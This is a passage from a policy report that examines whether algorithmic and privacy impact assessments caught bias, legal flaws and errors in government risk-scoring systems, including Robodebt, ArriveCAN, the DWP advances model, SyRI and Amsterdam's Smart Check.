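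The journalists obtained the model and its training data, rebuilt the system and found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender, as they reported with WIRED in an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city said that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The city may still have done a privacy assessment on paper, but it could not have included a measurement of the model's bias.

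Rotterdam paused the system in 2021, when government-backed auditors warned that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data could produce biased results. Although the system was already paused, journalists often get the credit for ending it. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, says the city discontinued it in 2023 after the Lighthouse investigation. The paper also argues that the city could have found the biases before launch by examining the model's categories against the history of Dutch welfare. That is plausible for inputs such as gender and language skills, although only a test could have shown how much they affected the scores.

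### Sweden's checks on parents of sick children

In 2013, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency introduced a machine learning model that gave risk scores to parents who claimed compensation for staying home with a sick child. The agency investigated those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analyzed 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of the people and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random, so the journalists could compare the model's choices with people's actual mistakes.

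| Group | Selection rate compared with the opposite group | Rate of wrongful selection compared with the opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| People with a foreign background | 2.5 times | 2.4 times |
| People without a university degree | 3.3 times | 3 times |
| People earning below the median | 3 times | 3 times |

The model's defenders could point to how often the people it selected had actually made mistakes. Among those selected, people with a foreign background were 1.2 times as likely to have made a mistake as people with a Swedish background. If fairness means that selections are equally reliable for every group, the model did not select people with a foreign background too readily. When groups make mistakes at different rates, a model usually can't equalize both this measure and the rate of wrongful selection, so the agency would have to choose between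 them. This defense doesn't work for women, because the random sample showed that they made no more mistakes than men, and the model's selections were slightly less reliable for them.

The inspectorate that supervises the agency did assess this system in 2018, five years after its introduction, and concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment." The agency rejected that finding and questioned the inspectorate's method.

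The agency later designed its own fairness test, though it is unclear whether the test was ever used. A group fails the first step only if its share of the selected people is double or half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. If women were half of the random sample, they could make up almost 80% of the people selected and the model would still pass. Groups that pass this step skip the next one, which examines how reliable the suspicions are. Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the test and found that the agency could have kept the model unchanged.

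The Swedish data protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry in June 2025 after reading the journalists' work. In *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), it asked, among other things, whether the agency had done a data protection impact assessment. The agency withdrew the model that summer, and in November IMY closed the case without a ruling because the system was no longer in use. Its decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), does not mention whether an assessment existed, so the agency may have done one.

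The agency gave a different reason for stopping. It told Computer Weekly that it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*). It had no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now send the agency data on absences. If that account is right, the prospect of new rules helped end a system that the agency had defended against its own inspectorate for seven years.

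Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen (2026), examined how seven agencies, including this one, guard against ethnic discrimination in their decisions. It found that they mostly react to events and do too little to identify the risks in advance. The Swedish government accepted that this lets discrimination go undetected, and noted that agencies are unsure which methods they are allowed to use to look for it.

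### The Dutch student grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive about €200 more a month in grant money, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). From 2012 to 2023, the student grant agency, DUO, scored more than 350,000 students on the risk that they were really living with their parents. The score ran from 0 to 180 and depended only on the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher. DUO staff then used the scores and their own criteria to choose students for home visits.

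The three criteria came out of a workshop in 2010. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), officials adjusted them after a pilot at 80 addresses, based on what seemed logical to them. Nobody recorded why each criterion had the weight it did.

Students with a non-European migration background made up 22% of grant recipients in 2014 but 36% of those the algorithm rated as high or very high risk. They were twice as likely as students with a Dutch background to get a high-risk rating. Staff then widened the gap, because within the high-risk group they were 5.5 times as likely to choose a student with a non-European background for a home visit. As in the childcare case, an assessment limited to the software would have missed much of the discrimination.

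DUO found misuse among 38.9% of the students it selected through the risk system in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, compared with almost 4% of those it checked at random in 2014 and 2017. DUO could cite this difference as evidence that the system helped it find misuse. Amnesty International says the law set a low burden of proof for DUO, so the higher figures probably include students it wrongly accused. Even if every finding was correct, DUO could not establish misuse in more than 60% of the cases it selected through the system.

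DUO had several chances to find the problem. The consulting firm PwC later identified four clear signals of possible bias between 2010 and 2023 that the agency did not handle carefully enough. In 2017, the childcare case led officials at the education ministry to ask whether the profile used race. They concluded that it used "objective criteria" and therefore could not be discriminatory. A second check in 2021 reached much the same conclusion. Both checks covered only the inputs, but education and distance were strong proxies for a migration background.

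DUO also had no written assessment. Education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf told parliament that DUO had not done a data protection impact assessment in 2012 because the duty dated only from May 2018, though the privacy regulator of the time had advised on the original bill (Kwint, Leijten and Dijkgraaf, *Vragen van de leden Kwint en Leijten*, 2023). *Onderzoeksrapport DUO Beheersing privacyaspecten proces uitwonendencontrole* (Auditdienst Rijk, 2023), a report by the central government's internal auditors, found that DUO still had no such assessment in 2023, five years after the duty began, although fraud investigations required one and compliance staff had recommended one at the end of 2022. During the audit, DUO was still deciding whether its risk profile counted as an algorithm.

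A privacy assessment might not have exposed the discrimination. The auditors noted that DUO did not use special categories of data, which include ethnicity, to build its selection list. That is reassuring for privacy, but the same observation misled officials in 2017 and 2021.

DUO could not measure the disparity with its own records because it held no data on students' migration backgrounds. After journalists raised the issue, the national statistics office supplied totals for groups of students, without identifying individuals. DUO could have asked for such figures before launch, since it had already settled on the scoring rule.

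In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested a method that does not need such data at the start. Their software repeatedly splits the students into groups to find those the algorithm treats most differently, then tests the differences on students left out of that search. In the 2014 data it found three groups, in which the algorithm had rated 3%, 19% and 50% of students as high risk. The researchers used the official totals to estimate that 10%, 17% and 41% of the students in these groups had a non-European migration background. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't prove unlawful discrimination, but DUO would have been able to use it to identify which groups to investigate.

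The system ended because of an investigation by the Higher Education Press Agency, Investico and the broadcaster NOS, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Dijkgraaf ordered random checks in June 2023, and the government apologized the following March. In November 2024 the data protection authority found the algorithm discriminatory and unlawful, the technology site Computable reported. That month the government said it would reverse the decisions based on the system, and it set aside €61 million for compensation.

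### Which assessments were compulsory

The table compares the dates of each system with the first relevant duty to assess it.

| System | Years in use | First duty to assess | Earliest known official check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015–2019 | None | Legal advice, 2014 |
| Dutch childcare model | By 2014 until at least 2018 | GDPR, May 2018 | Regulator's investigation, public by May 2019 |
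| Rotterdam welfare model | 2017–2021 | GDPR, May 2018 | Outside audit, 2021 |
| Swedish social insurance | 2013–2025 | GDPR, May 2018 | Inspectorate's report, 2018 |
| Dutch student grants | 2012–2023 | GDPR, May 2018 | Regulator's advice on the bill, before 2012 |

The student grant case is the only one in which auditors have established that an agency skipped a compulsory assessment, a failure at the second step of the detection chain.

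### Robodebt and Canada's questionnaire

If Canada's current directive had applied in Australia in 2014, it would probably have covered Robodebt. The scheme used simple arithmetic, but the directive also covers systems that do not use machine learning, and Robodebt replaced an official's judgment about what someone had earned. The department might have argued that it was only applying a formula in the law, but the law did not prescribe income averaging.

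The current American memorandum would not have covered it, because the memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-written rules. The same exclusion would apply to DUO's three-part score, so two of the five systems could still go unassessed under the American rules. Amnesty International considers it unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers DUO's score.

If the Department of Human Services had been asked in June 2014 whether the project needed new legal authority, it would probably have answered no, and it may have believed that. The requirement to consult lawyers at the concept stage would have mattered more than the question, because it would have given the department a reason to get the kind of advice that the Department of Social Services received that November. But officials who later concealed the legal problem could also have entered a false answer.

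An honest team would have had to explain why it used yearly income to calculate a fortnightly entitlement. Recalculating a hundred old cases with real payslips would have exposed the error in days, but filling in the form does not include that test. A peer reviewer could have spotted the flaw without any data, as the example of the woman who lost her job shows. The reviewer would not have needed special expertise, since Holmes called averaging "patently unreliable."

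The form's questions about impact would have added the most. The team would have had to describe what happens to people the system wrongly includes. In Robodebt, people on low incomes would receive demands for money they didn't owe. The commission found that officials had given this little thought, so they could have learned something new by answering. If the answers had put the scheme at Level III, a person would also have had to make the final decision on each debt. That would have helped only if the person had looked for evidence of real earnings instead of simply approving a debt based on averaged income.

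The department could truthfully have reported in an assessment that people could appeal, and it would have earned credit for this. Some appeals succeeded, but the department kept applying the method that tribunal members had rejected. Asking whether an appeal process existed would not have revealed that. After launch, it would have been more useful to ask how many appeals succeeded and what the department changed as a result.

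The form would therefore probably have raised two of the failures before 2015, the unreliable data and the harm to recipients. Officials already knew about other failures. One department had the legal advice before launch, and the tribunal decisions and public criticism came while the scheme was running. The government would not have learned anything new about those problems by answering more questions.

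Publication might still have changed the outcome. Canada's rules would have required the department to publish its answers before launch, including its claim that no new legal authority was necessary. Welfare lawyers could then have challenged that claim in 2015, before most of the notices went out. Signing a false answer would also have been riskier for a senior official than keeping quiet about advice the public did not know existed.

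## Failures of systems that had been assessed

In the summer of 2022, Canada's border app, ArriveCAN, wrongly told about 10,200 travelers to quarantine. The government had published an AIA for the app eight months earlier, but it covered a different function, scanning vaccination certificates. Of the five systems in this section, only ArriveCAN had a general AIA. The other four, one Dutch and three British, had narrower assessments of privacy or equality, so they are weaker evidence about AIAs.

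| System | Assessment | Who exposed the failure | First step to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArriveCAN, Canada | General AIA, for one function | Travelers who complained | Scope |
| Universal Credit advances model, UK | Fairness analysis after launch | The department's own analysts | Timing, then action |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Privacy assessment of the law | Civil rights groups, in court | Scope |
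| South Wales Police facial recognition | Privacy and equality assessments | A Cardiff resident, in court | Accuracy of the answers |
| 2020 exam grades, England | Equality assessment and analysis | Students and schools | Accuracy of the answers |

### ArriveCAN's quarantine notices

ArriveCAN launched in April 2020 to collect travel and health details from people entering Canada. By 2022 it also worked out whether each traveler was exempt from a 14-day quarantine, mainly by checking their proof of vaccination.

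The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) traces the error to version 3.0 of the app, released on June 28, 2022. If iPhone users selected the travelers for a trip, saved the form and finished it later, the app never calculated their exemption and left the answer at its default value, "false." Border officers could not see this because they used a separate program that did its own calculation and correctly showed these travelers as exempt. After the officers let them through, the app sent them notices to quarantine or risk a fine of up to $5,000. It also passed the wrong status to the Public Health Agency of Canada, whose staff could call to check that they were at home.

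The published AIA is listed on the Open Government Portal as "ArriveCAN Proof of Vaccination Recognition," with an October 2021 release date. It covered the software that reads vaccination certificates, not the step that failed. But the Public Health Agency also made a broader claim in the assessment, that the effect of the app's outputs was "both reversible and brief in duration," because an officer would inspect any certificate the app could not read. This claim helped put the app at Level II of four.

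The reasoning works for an unreadable certificate, which an officer can look at on the spot, but not for a notice sent after the traveler has left the border. An officer's decision changed the app's record only if the officer edited something on the screen, and for these travelers nothing on the screen was wrong. The harm was also not reversible, since someone who arrived on June 28 could have finished the full 14-day quarantine by July 12, two weeks before the government emailed a correction.

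Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, noticed that the agency had given two incompatible answers about human involvement in the AIA, according to Global News' *Experts warn ArriveCAN app could be violating constitutionally protected rights* (2022). The agency wrote in one place that decisions "may be rendered without direct human involvement" and in another that the app would only assist human decision-makers. To find out which was true, a reviewer would have had to trace what happened after the officer's check. If the notices already worked the same way in October 2021, the reviewer would have found that the app could order someone to quarantine without any officer agreeing.

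The assessment also came late. A witness told a House of Commons committee that the only AIA available dated from a year and a half after the app's launch, according to openparliament.ca. That criticism is a little unfair with respect to the scanning function, since nobody had a COVID-19 vaccination certificate when the app launched in April 2020. The witness's stronger complaint was that the government kept changing the app without updating the AIA, despite the directive. The June 2022 update that introduced the defect also added an advance customs declaration to the iPhone version.

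The Public Health Agency of Canada had evaluated privacy separately, for the app in July 2020, as described in its *COVID-19* (2020), and for the linked enforcement system in April 2022. An interim rule allowed these shorter evaluations in place of full privacy impact assessments for urgent pandemic work.

The Canada Border Services Agency, which ran the app, defended its testing, arguing that no developer can find every error before release. It had run more than 1,800 test cases on version 3.0 and over 2,700 more to check that existing features still worked. Emergency rules changed every month or two, so the agency had put out 177 releases in two and a half years. The error affected only 0.5% of submissions, too few to stand out in routine monitoring.

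The commissioner accepted that no system could be perfect and that monitoring would probably have missed the error. But saving a form and finishing it later is not unusual, and the agency did not show that an urgent rule change had caused the defect. The agency also knew that this kind of mistake could happen. Since at least April 27, its contact page had included a form for vaccinated travelers who had received a notice to quarantine.

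Automatically comparing the records of two government systems would have been a better way to find the error than watching totals. The systems recorded opposite conclusions about each affected traveler, so mismatches would have started to appear on the first day. Although an AIA could not have predicted a coding error eight months ahead, it could have led the agency to build that comparison or to hold back any notice until an officer had confirmed it. Instead, the agency learned of the problem from travelers' complaints and identified the defect on July 14, more than two weeks after the release.

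### The model for Universal Credit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) measured how its fraud model treated different groups, found problems, and kept the model running.

People who apply for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people, can ask for a repayable advance to live on until their first payment. Since 2021, a machine learning model has scored these requests for fraud risk, and staff check the high-risk ones before any money goes out. The model scores almost a million requests a year, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* by Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group.

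An internal DWP analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It became public through a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fuller assessment published in July 2025, covers April 2024 to March 2025 and appears to contain the latest figures by group.

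| Group | Comparison group | How often the model flagged them, relative to the comparison group | How often staff refused a flagged request, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 16–24 | Age 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Age 25–34 | Age 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Age 45–54 | Age 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Age 55–65 | Age 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Age 66 and over | Age 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
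| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department treats a refusal by staff as confirmation that the model was right. On that measure, the model performed poorly for older applicants. It flagged people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but the flags were correct only about three-fifths as often. The figure of 49 for people over 65 rests on only 0.1% of the data, because few people that age can claim the benefit.

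The result for non-UK nationals can be used to argue both for and against the model's fairness. If the model flagged 20 of every 1,000 requests from UK nationals and staff refused half of those, then at the published ratios it would flag about 45 of every 1,000 requests from non-UK nationals and staff would refuse about 22. A flag is equally reliable for both groups, which is the department's best argument that the model is fair. But about 23 of every 1,000 non-UK applicants would be checked but not refused, compared with 10 of every 1,000 UK applicants. The department treated this difference as a reason to retrain the model.

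It was less demanding about couples. The model flagged them almost as often as single people, yet staff refused their flagged requests only a quarter as often. The department called this a "good" outcome because both ratios were below 1. That test considers only whether the ratios are above or below 1, not by how much, so a group can pass even when its flags are nearly always wrong.

Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that the department could test. It does not analyze a characteristic if fewer than 70% of people respond, and too few of the people flagged had answered its optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination." Group totals from the national statistics office might make the missing tests possible, as they did in the Dutch student grant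 case.

The department acknowledged that, for some age groups, the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect." It still concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination, and promised to retrain the model while continuing to use it. Its transparency record from that December, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, repeats this conclusion in the space for impact assessments without adding detail. The department withheld 17 fields of the record, saying the information could help fraudsters.

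It defends keeping the model on the grounds that flagged requests are about three times as likely to be fraudulent as randomly chosen ones, and that the harm is small. The median delay for a flagged request that staff approved was one day. That is a fair point, but a median does not show how long the worst delays were, and people who ask for an advance may have nothing to live on.

The savings are small too. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reported in April that the department's top official told MPs the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals. The department did not say whether this exceeded the cost of the tool. It also has not published how many requests the model flagged, so outsiders cannot work out how many honest applicants it delayed for each fraud it stopped.

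The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, closed its inquiry into the department in August 2026 without further action. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA said it was assured, on the basis of classified material, that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model." But a model can pick out foreign nationals without using nationality, through proxies like those in the Dutch student grant checks. The IMA also concluded that EU citizens were at no increased risk of disadvantage, but the public cannot check this because the department's figures do not separate EU citizens from other foreigners.

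The department had also promised an assessment of the model's effectiveness. It wrote to MPs about it on July 10, and Parliament published the correspondence in September as the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). In October an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and for the outcomes by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the minister's reply that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation." The minister gave no breakdown. The word "directly" matters because the advances model sends requests to staff who then look for fraud. By November the department was testing another model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, IBTimes UK reported in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

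This failure was milder than ArriveCAN's, and the assessment did identify it. It doesn't count as a catch, because the model had been in use for about three years by the February 2024 analysis, and more than a year later the department was still using it and it still had disparities.

### Whether human review makes up for the flaws

Every agency in this section pointed to human involvement as a safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the requirement makes things worse, because agencies can adopt faulty tools with a false sense of security and then blame the staff who operate them.

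The British department partly addresses this. It doesn't show staff a risk score or tell them that the model sent them a request, and it mixes in randomly chosen requests. Staff therefore have less reason to defer to the model. They also don't appear to simply approve its choices, because if they had refused every flagged request, the last column of the table would contain only ones.

That protects an honest applicant more from a wrongful refusal than from the check itself. Statistical analysis showed that the model flags foreign nationals more than twice as often, a pattern that staff also cannot see when they review one request at a time.

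In ArriveCAN's human review, officers reached the right conclusion about the affected travelers, but the app sent the notices anyway. The privacy commissioner's remedy was to let an adverse decision take effect only after an identifiable person has taken a positive step, such as selecting an option on a screen. An assessor can check this without statistics by asking what happens if the official does nothing.

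Green would go further by requiring an agency to show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and by having the public review and approve that evidence before the agency can use the algorithm. A simple test could provide the evidence. An agency could insert known errors into the cases its staff review and count how many they find. None of the agencies discussed here appears to have published such a test.

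### SyRI and an assessment of the law

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, allowed Dutch public bodies to combine their records and look for people likely to be committing benefit or tax fraud. A law in force since 2014 let it use 17 categories of data, including work, debts, housing and education. The social affairs ministry ran the system on particular neighborhoods. Residents whose records matched a secret risk model could be put on a list for investigation, and no one was required to tell them.

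Several civil rights groups sued, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque and hard to verify to justify the intrusion on private life.

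The government told the court that it had assessed the effects on privacy when it drafted the legislation and did not have to do so again for each project. But officials could choose a different neighborhood, data and risk indicators for each project, and the earlier assessment could not cover choices they had yet to make. The court also criticized the lack of any full independent review before the minister approved a project.

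The government also argued that a risk report was only a signal for human investigators, and that publishing the model would help people evade it. The court replied that a report could significantly affect someone's private life even if no decision followed automatically. Keeping the model secret also weakened the government's case, because the judges could not confirm its claim that SyRI was a fairly simple system.

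The court saw a risk that SyRI would discriminate, since the ministry used it only in so-called problem districts. The ruling did not establish that it did, and nobody could measure the effect without the model. The failure was a legal one, and the Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, had foreseen part of it. In 2014 the Council warned that it could hardly think of any personal data that the list of categories left out, but the government kept the list broad.

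### Facial recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police prepared a data protection impact assessment and an equality impact assessment for its live facial recognition cameras, which it began to use in 2017. The cameras compared the faces of passersby with a watchlist and alerted officers to possible matches. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, took the police to court. He believed the cameras had scanned him while he was shopping and again at a protest.

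He lost at first, in September 2019, when two judges found both assessments adequate. The Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2020 and held that the use was unlawful because the police had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The police had written the data protection assessment on the basis that they were not infringing the right to private life, so they had not dealt properly with the risks to that right.

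The simpler error, on equality, was that the police had never checked, themselves or through anyone independent, whether the software was biased by race or sex. They argued that they had no evidence of bias when they began, and that officers looked at every match before approaching anyone. The court answered that the law required them to find out whether the software was biased. It did not accept human checks as a substitute, in part because people also misidentify faces.

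Testing the software would have been difficult. The manufacturer treated its training data as a trade secret, and the police, for good privacy reasons, immediately deleted faces that produced no match, so there was no record of everyone the cameras had scanned. But the police could have tested the software on volunteers. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police commissioned such a test of a later version from the National Physical Laboratory, which published the results in 2023. It found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the setting the police used, but did find one at more permissive settings.

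The court never found that the software was biased, so the established failure is that the police used it unlawfully. A single peer reviewer may do no better than the two senior judges who made the first ruling. Even with lawyers on both sides pointing out the weaknesses, they approved assessments that three other judges rejected 11 months later.

### Exam grades without exams

After the pandemic led England to cancel its school exams in 2020, teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then calculated grades using a statistical model that relied mainly on each school's results in earlier years, adjusted for how well the current students had done in previous exams.

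Suppose a school had 20 chemistry students and nobody there had earned the top grade, A*, in three years. Unless this year's group had a much stronger record, the model would give the school no A* grades, so the student ranked first would get an A at best, however good she was. The teacher's prediction counted fully only in very small classes, because five students, for example, are too few to show a reliable pattern.

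In the spring, Ofqual consulted on how the process was likely to affect equality. On results day it published an analysis that compared groups of students by characteristics such as sex, ethnicity and family income, and it found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. That may well have been correct on average, but gains for some students in a group did not help others in it who lost grades because of their schools' history.

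The A-level results came out on August 13, and the model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' predictions. Students protested, and on August 17 Ofqual and the government dropped the calculated grades and let students keep the teacher's grade if it was higher. By then, universities had turned some students away.

Ofqual argued that teachers' predictions were far too generous overall, which was true, and that nearly all the calculated grades were within one grade of the prediction. Teachers had also supplied the ranking, so people were involved throughout. But one grade can decide a university place. No court ruled on the grades, so the best evidence that their pattern was materially wrong is Ofqual's own testing. On 2019 data, the model reproduced the actual grade in roughly 60% of cases in many A-level subjects. That figure probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Ofqual had no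 teacher rankings for 2019 and ranked students by their real exam marks. Exam marking is also imprecise, so no method would have scored 100%.

The small-class rule also favoured private schools, which have more small classes, so more of their students kept generous predictions. Their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives. A parliamentary committee had called in July for the model's immediate release, but Ofqual published the model and these figures on results day, too late for anyone outside to act on them. A month's notice would have given statisticians time to find the model's problem with strong students at weak schools, which can be seen without personal data.

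### Privacy and equality assessments as evidence about AIAs

A data protection impact assessment covers personal information and an equality assessment covers legally protected groups, while a general AIA covers both and more. Even a perfect privacy assessment could have approved the exam model, for example, so a narrow assessment's failure to catch a problem outside its subject is weak evidence about whether AIAs work.

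Asking what Canada's questionnaire would have added in each case is one way to judge how far the evidence carries over. It would probably have helped most with the exam grades, because the team has to describe what happens to people the system overlooks, and an honest answer would have described the strong student at a weak school. For the police cameras, the form would have shown that the bias test was missing, but the police could have made up the lost points on other questions and gone ahead.

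The form would have added less for the Universal Credit model, because the British department had already measured the disparities and published its reasons for accepting them, about as much as the Canadian form requires. For SyRI, the result would have depended on whether officials completed one form for the whole system or one for each project. ArriveCAN shows that a department can also set the scope of an assessment too narrowly.

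In all five cases, as with any AIA, the organization that wanted the system wrote the assessment, so the pressures on the writers were more similar to those in an AIA than the contents were. Canada's AIAs have the advantage of being published, whereas the British department went to court to keep details of its model's data risks secret. Publication let Scassa find the contradiction in ArriveCAN's answers, but she pointed it out publicly only after the notices had gone out.

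## Systems stopped or changed after an assessment

In November 2023 Amsterdam abandoned a welfare fraud model because it could not rule out that the model discriminated. This is the best-documented case of a government dropping an AI system after assessing it. The city had completed a written human rights assessment, but found the bias by testing the model on real applications. Evidence from other places is thinner, and no American agency appears to have publicly linked a retired system to a finding of harm.

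### How Amsterdam designed its model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker screens the application and can pass it to investigators. They may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit without notice, and the applicant may have to wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

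Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. They also chose a type of model whose scores are easier to explain than those of most machine learning systems. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

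The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could pick up any prejudice in the investigators' judgments. Lighthouse Reports, which persuaded the city to run tests for it, also pointed out that more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy," although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many people.

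The city also had to decide what it meant by fairness. The table shows how the first version of the model performed on four common measures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
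| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, while Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That is a reasonable aim, but non-Dutch applicants were only 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged on this measure, compared with 1.7 times among people whose applications needed no investigation.

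### The test before the pilot

In May 2022, the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous 11 months. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The analysts also checked the caseworkers' choices, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

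The team tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. They gave less weight to cases in which a non-Western applicant had merited investigation and more weight to cases in which one had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the association in the data between errors and characteristics common among non-Western applicants.

The difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents, who had already fared worse than other applicants under the first model, fared even worse after the correction. The city did not notice this because it had not tested for parenthood, and Lighthouse Reports found it later.

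By the spring of 2023, the project had passed nearly every check, and an assessment that ended then would have cleared the model for use. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, says the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

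### The live pilot and the decision to stop

During the pilot, in the spring and summer of 2023, the model screened nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at choosing whom to send.

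Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, and the city could have fixed that by raising it. The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain.

openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favorable account. It reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Neither account of the model's performance rests on a direct comparison, because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

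The two descriptions of the bias can both be right, because the pilot was small. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. Even if the model treated both groups identically, chance would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five, so the city could not tell whether the difference it measured would last.

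Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, decided to stop instead, because the project could not meet the condition that it rule out unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

After stopping the model, Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that the city had avoided dealing with this bias by stopping. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

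### What each check found

| Check | What it found | What the city did |
|---|---|---|
| Written assessments of privacy, human rights and AI risks | Risks that could be reduced, and some that would remain | Took measures and continued |
| Participation Council, March 2022 | Use of age was discriminatory; use of personal data was disproportionate | Removed age and other variables, and continued |
| Test on past applications, May 2022 | Bias against non-Western nationals and men | Reweighted the training data |
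| Live pilot, 2023 | Signs of bias against women and Dutch nationals; too many flags | Stopped the project |
| Hans de Zwart, outside adviser, November 2023 | Unavoidable risk of unequal treatment; usefulness not shown | Stopped the project the same month |

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and their advocates. Two months before the city's first bias test, it called for an end to the project, arguing that around 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's data in this way. The members saw the risk before the engineers had measured it, though they could not have known which groups the model would treat worse. The council could only advise, and it no longer exists.

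It is hard to attribute any specific effect to the written human rights assessment. The city used the Dutch FRAIA, but the register entry gives only its name, although it links to the privacy assessment. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the FRAIA identified a risk of bias. De Zwart, a digital rights advocate, said the city had used every recommended tool, including the human rights assessment, and had still gone ahead with a bad idea.

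If the bias tests and the pilot count as part of the assessment, Amsterdam used it to catch the problem before the model could affect tens of thousands of people. There is no evidence that the written documents alone led to the catch. Either way, we can't infer much from this case about what a mandatory form would achieve in an ordinary agency, because Amsterdam tested its model far more thoroughly than most governments do and had a politician willing to end the project.

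### Street cameras in San José

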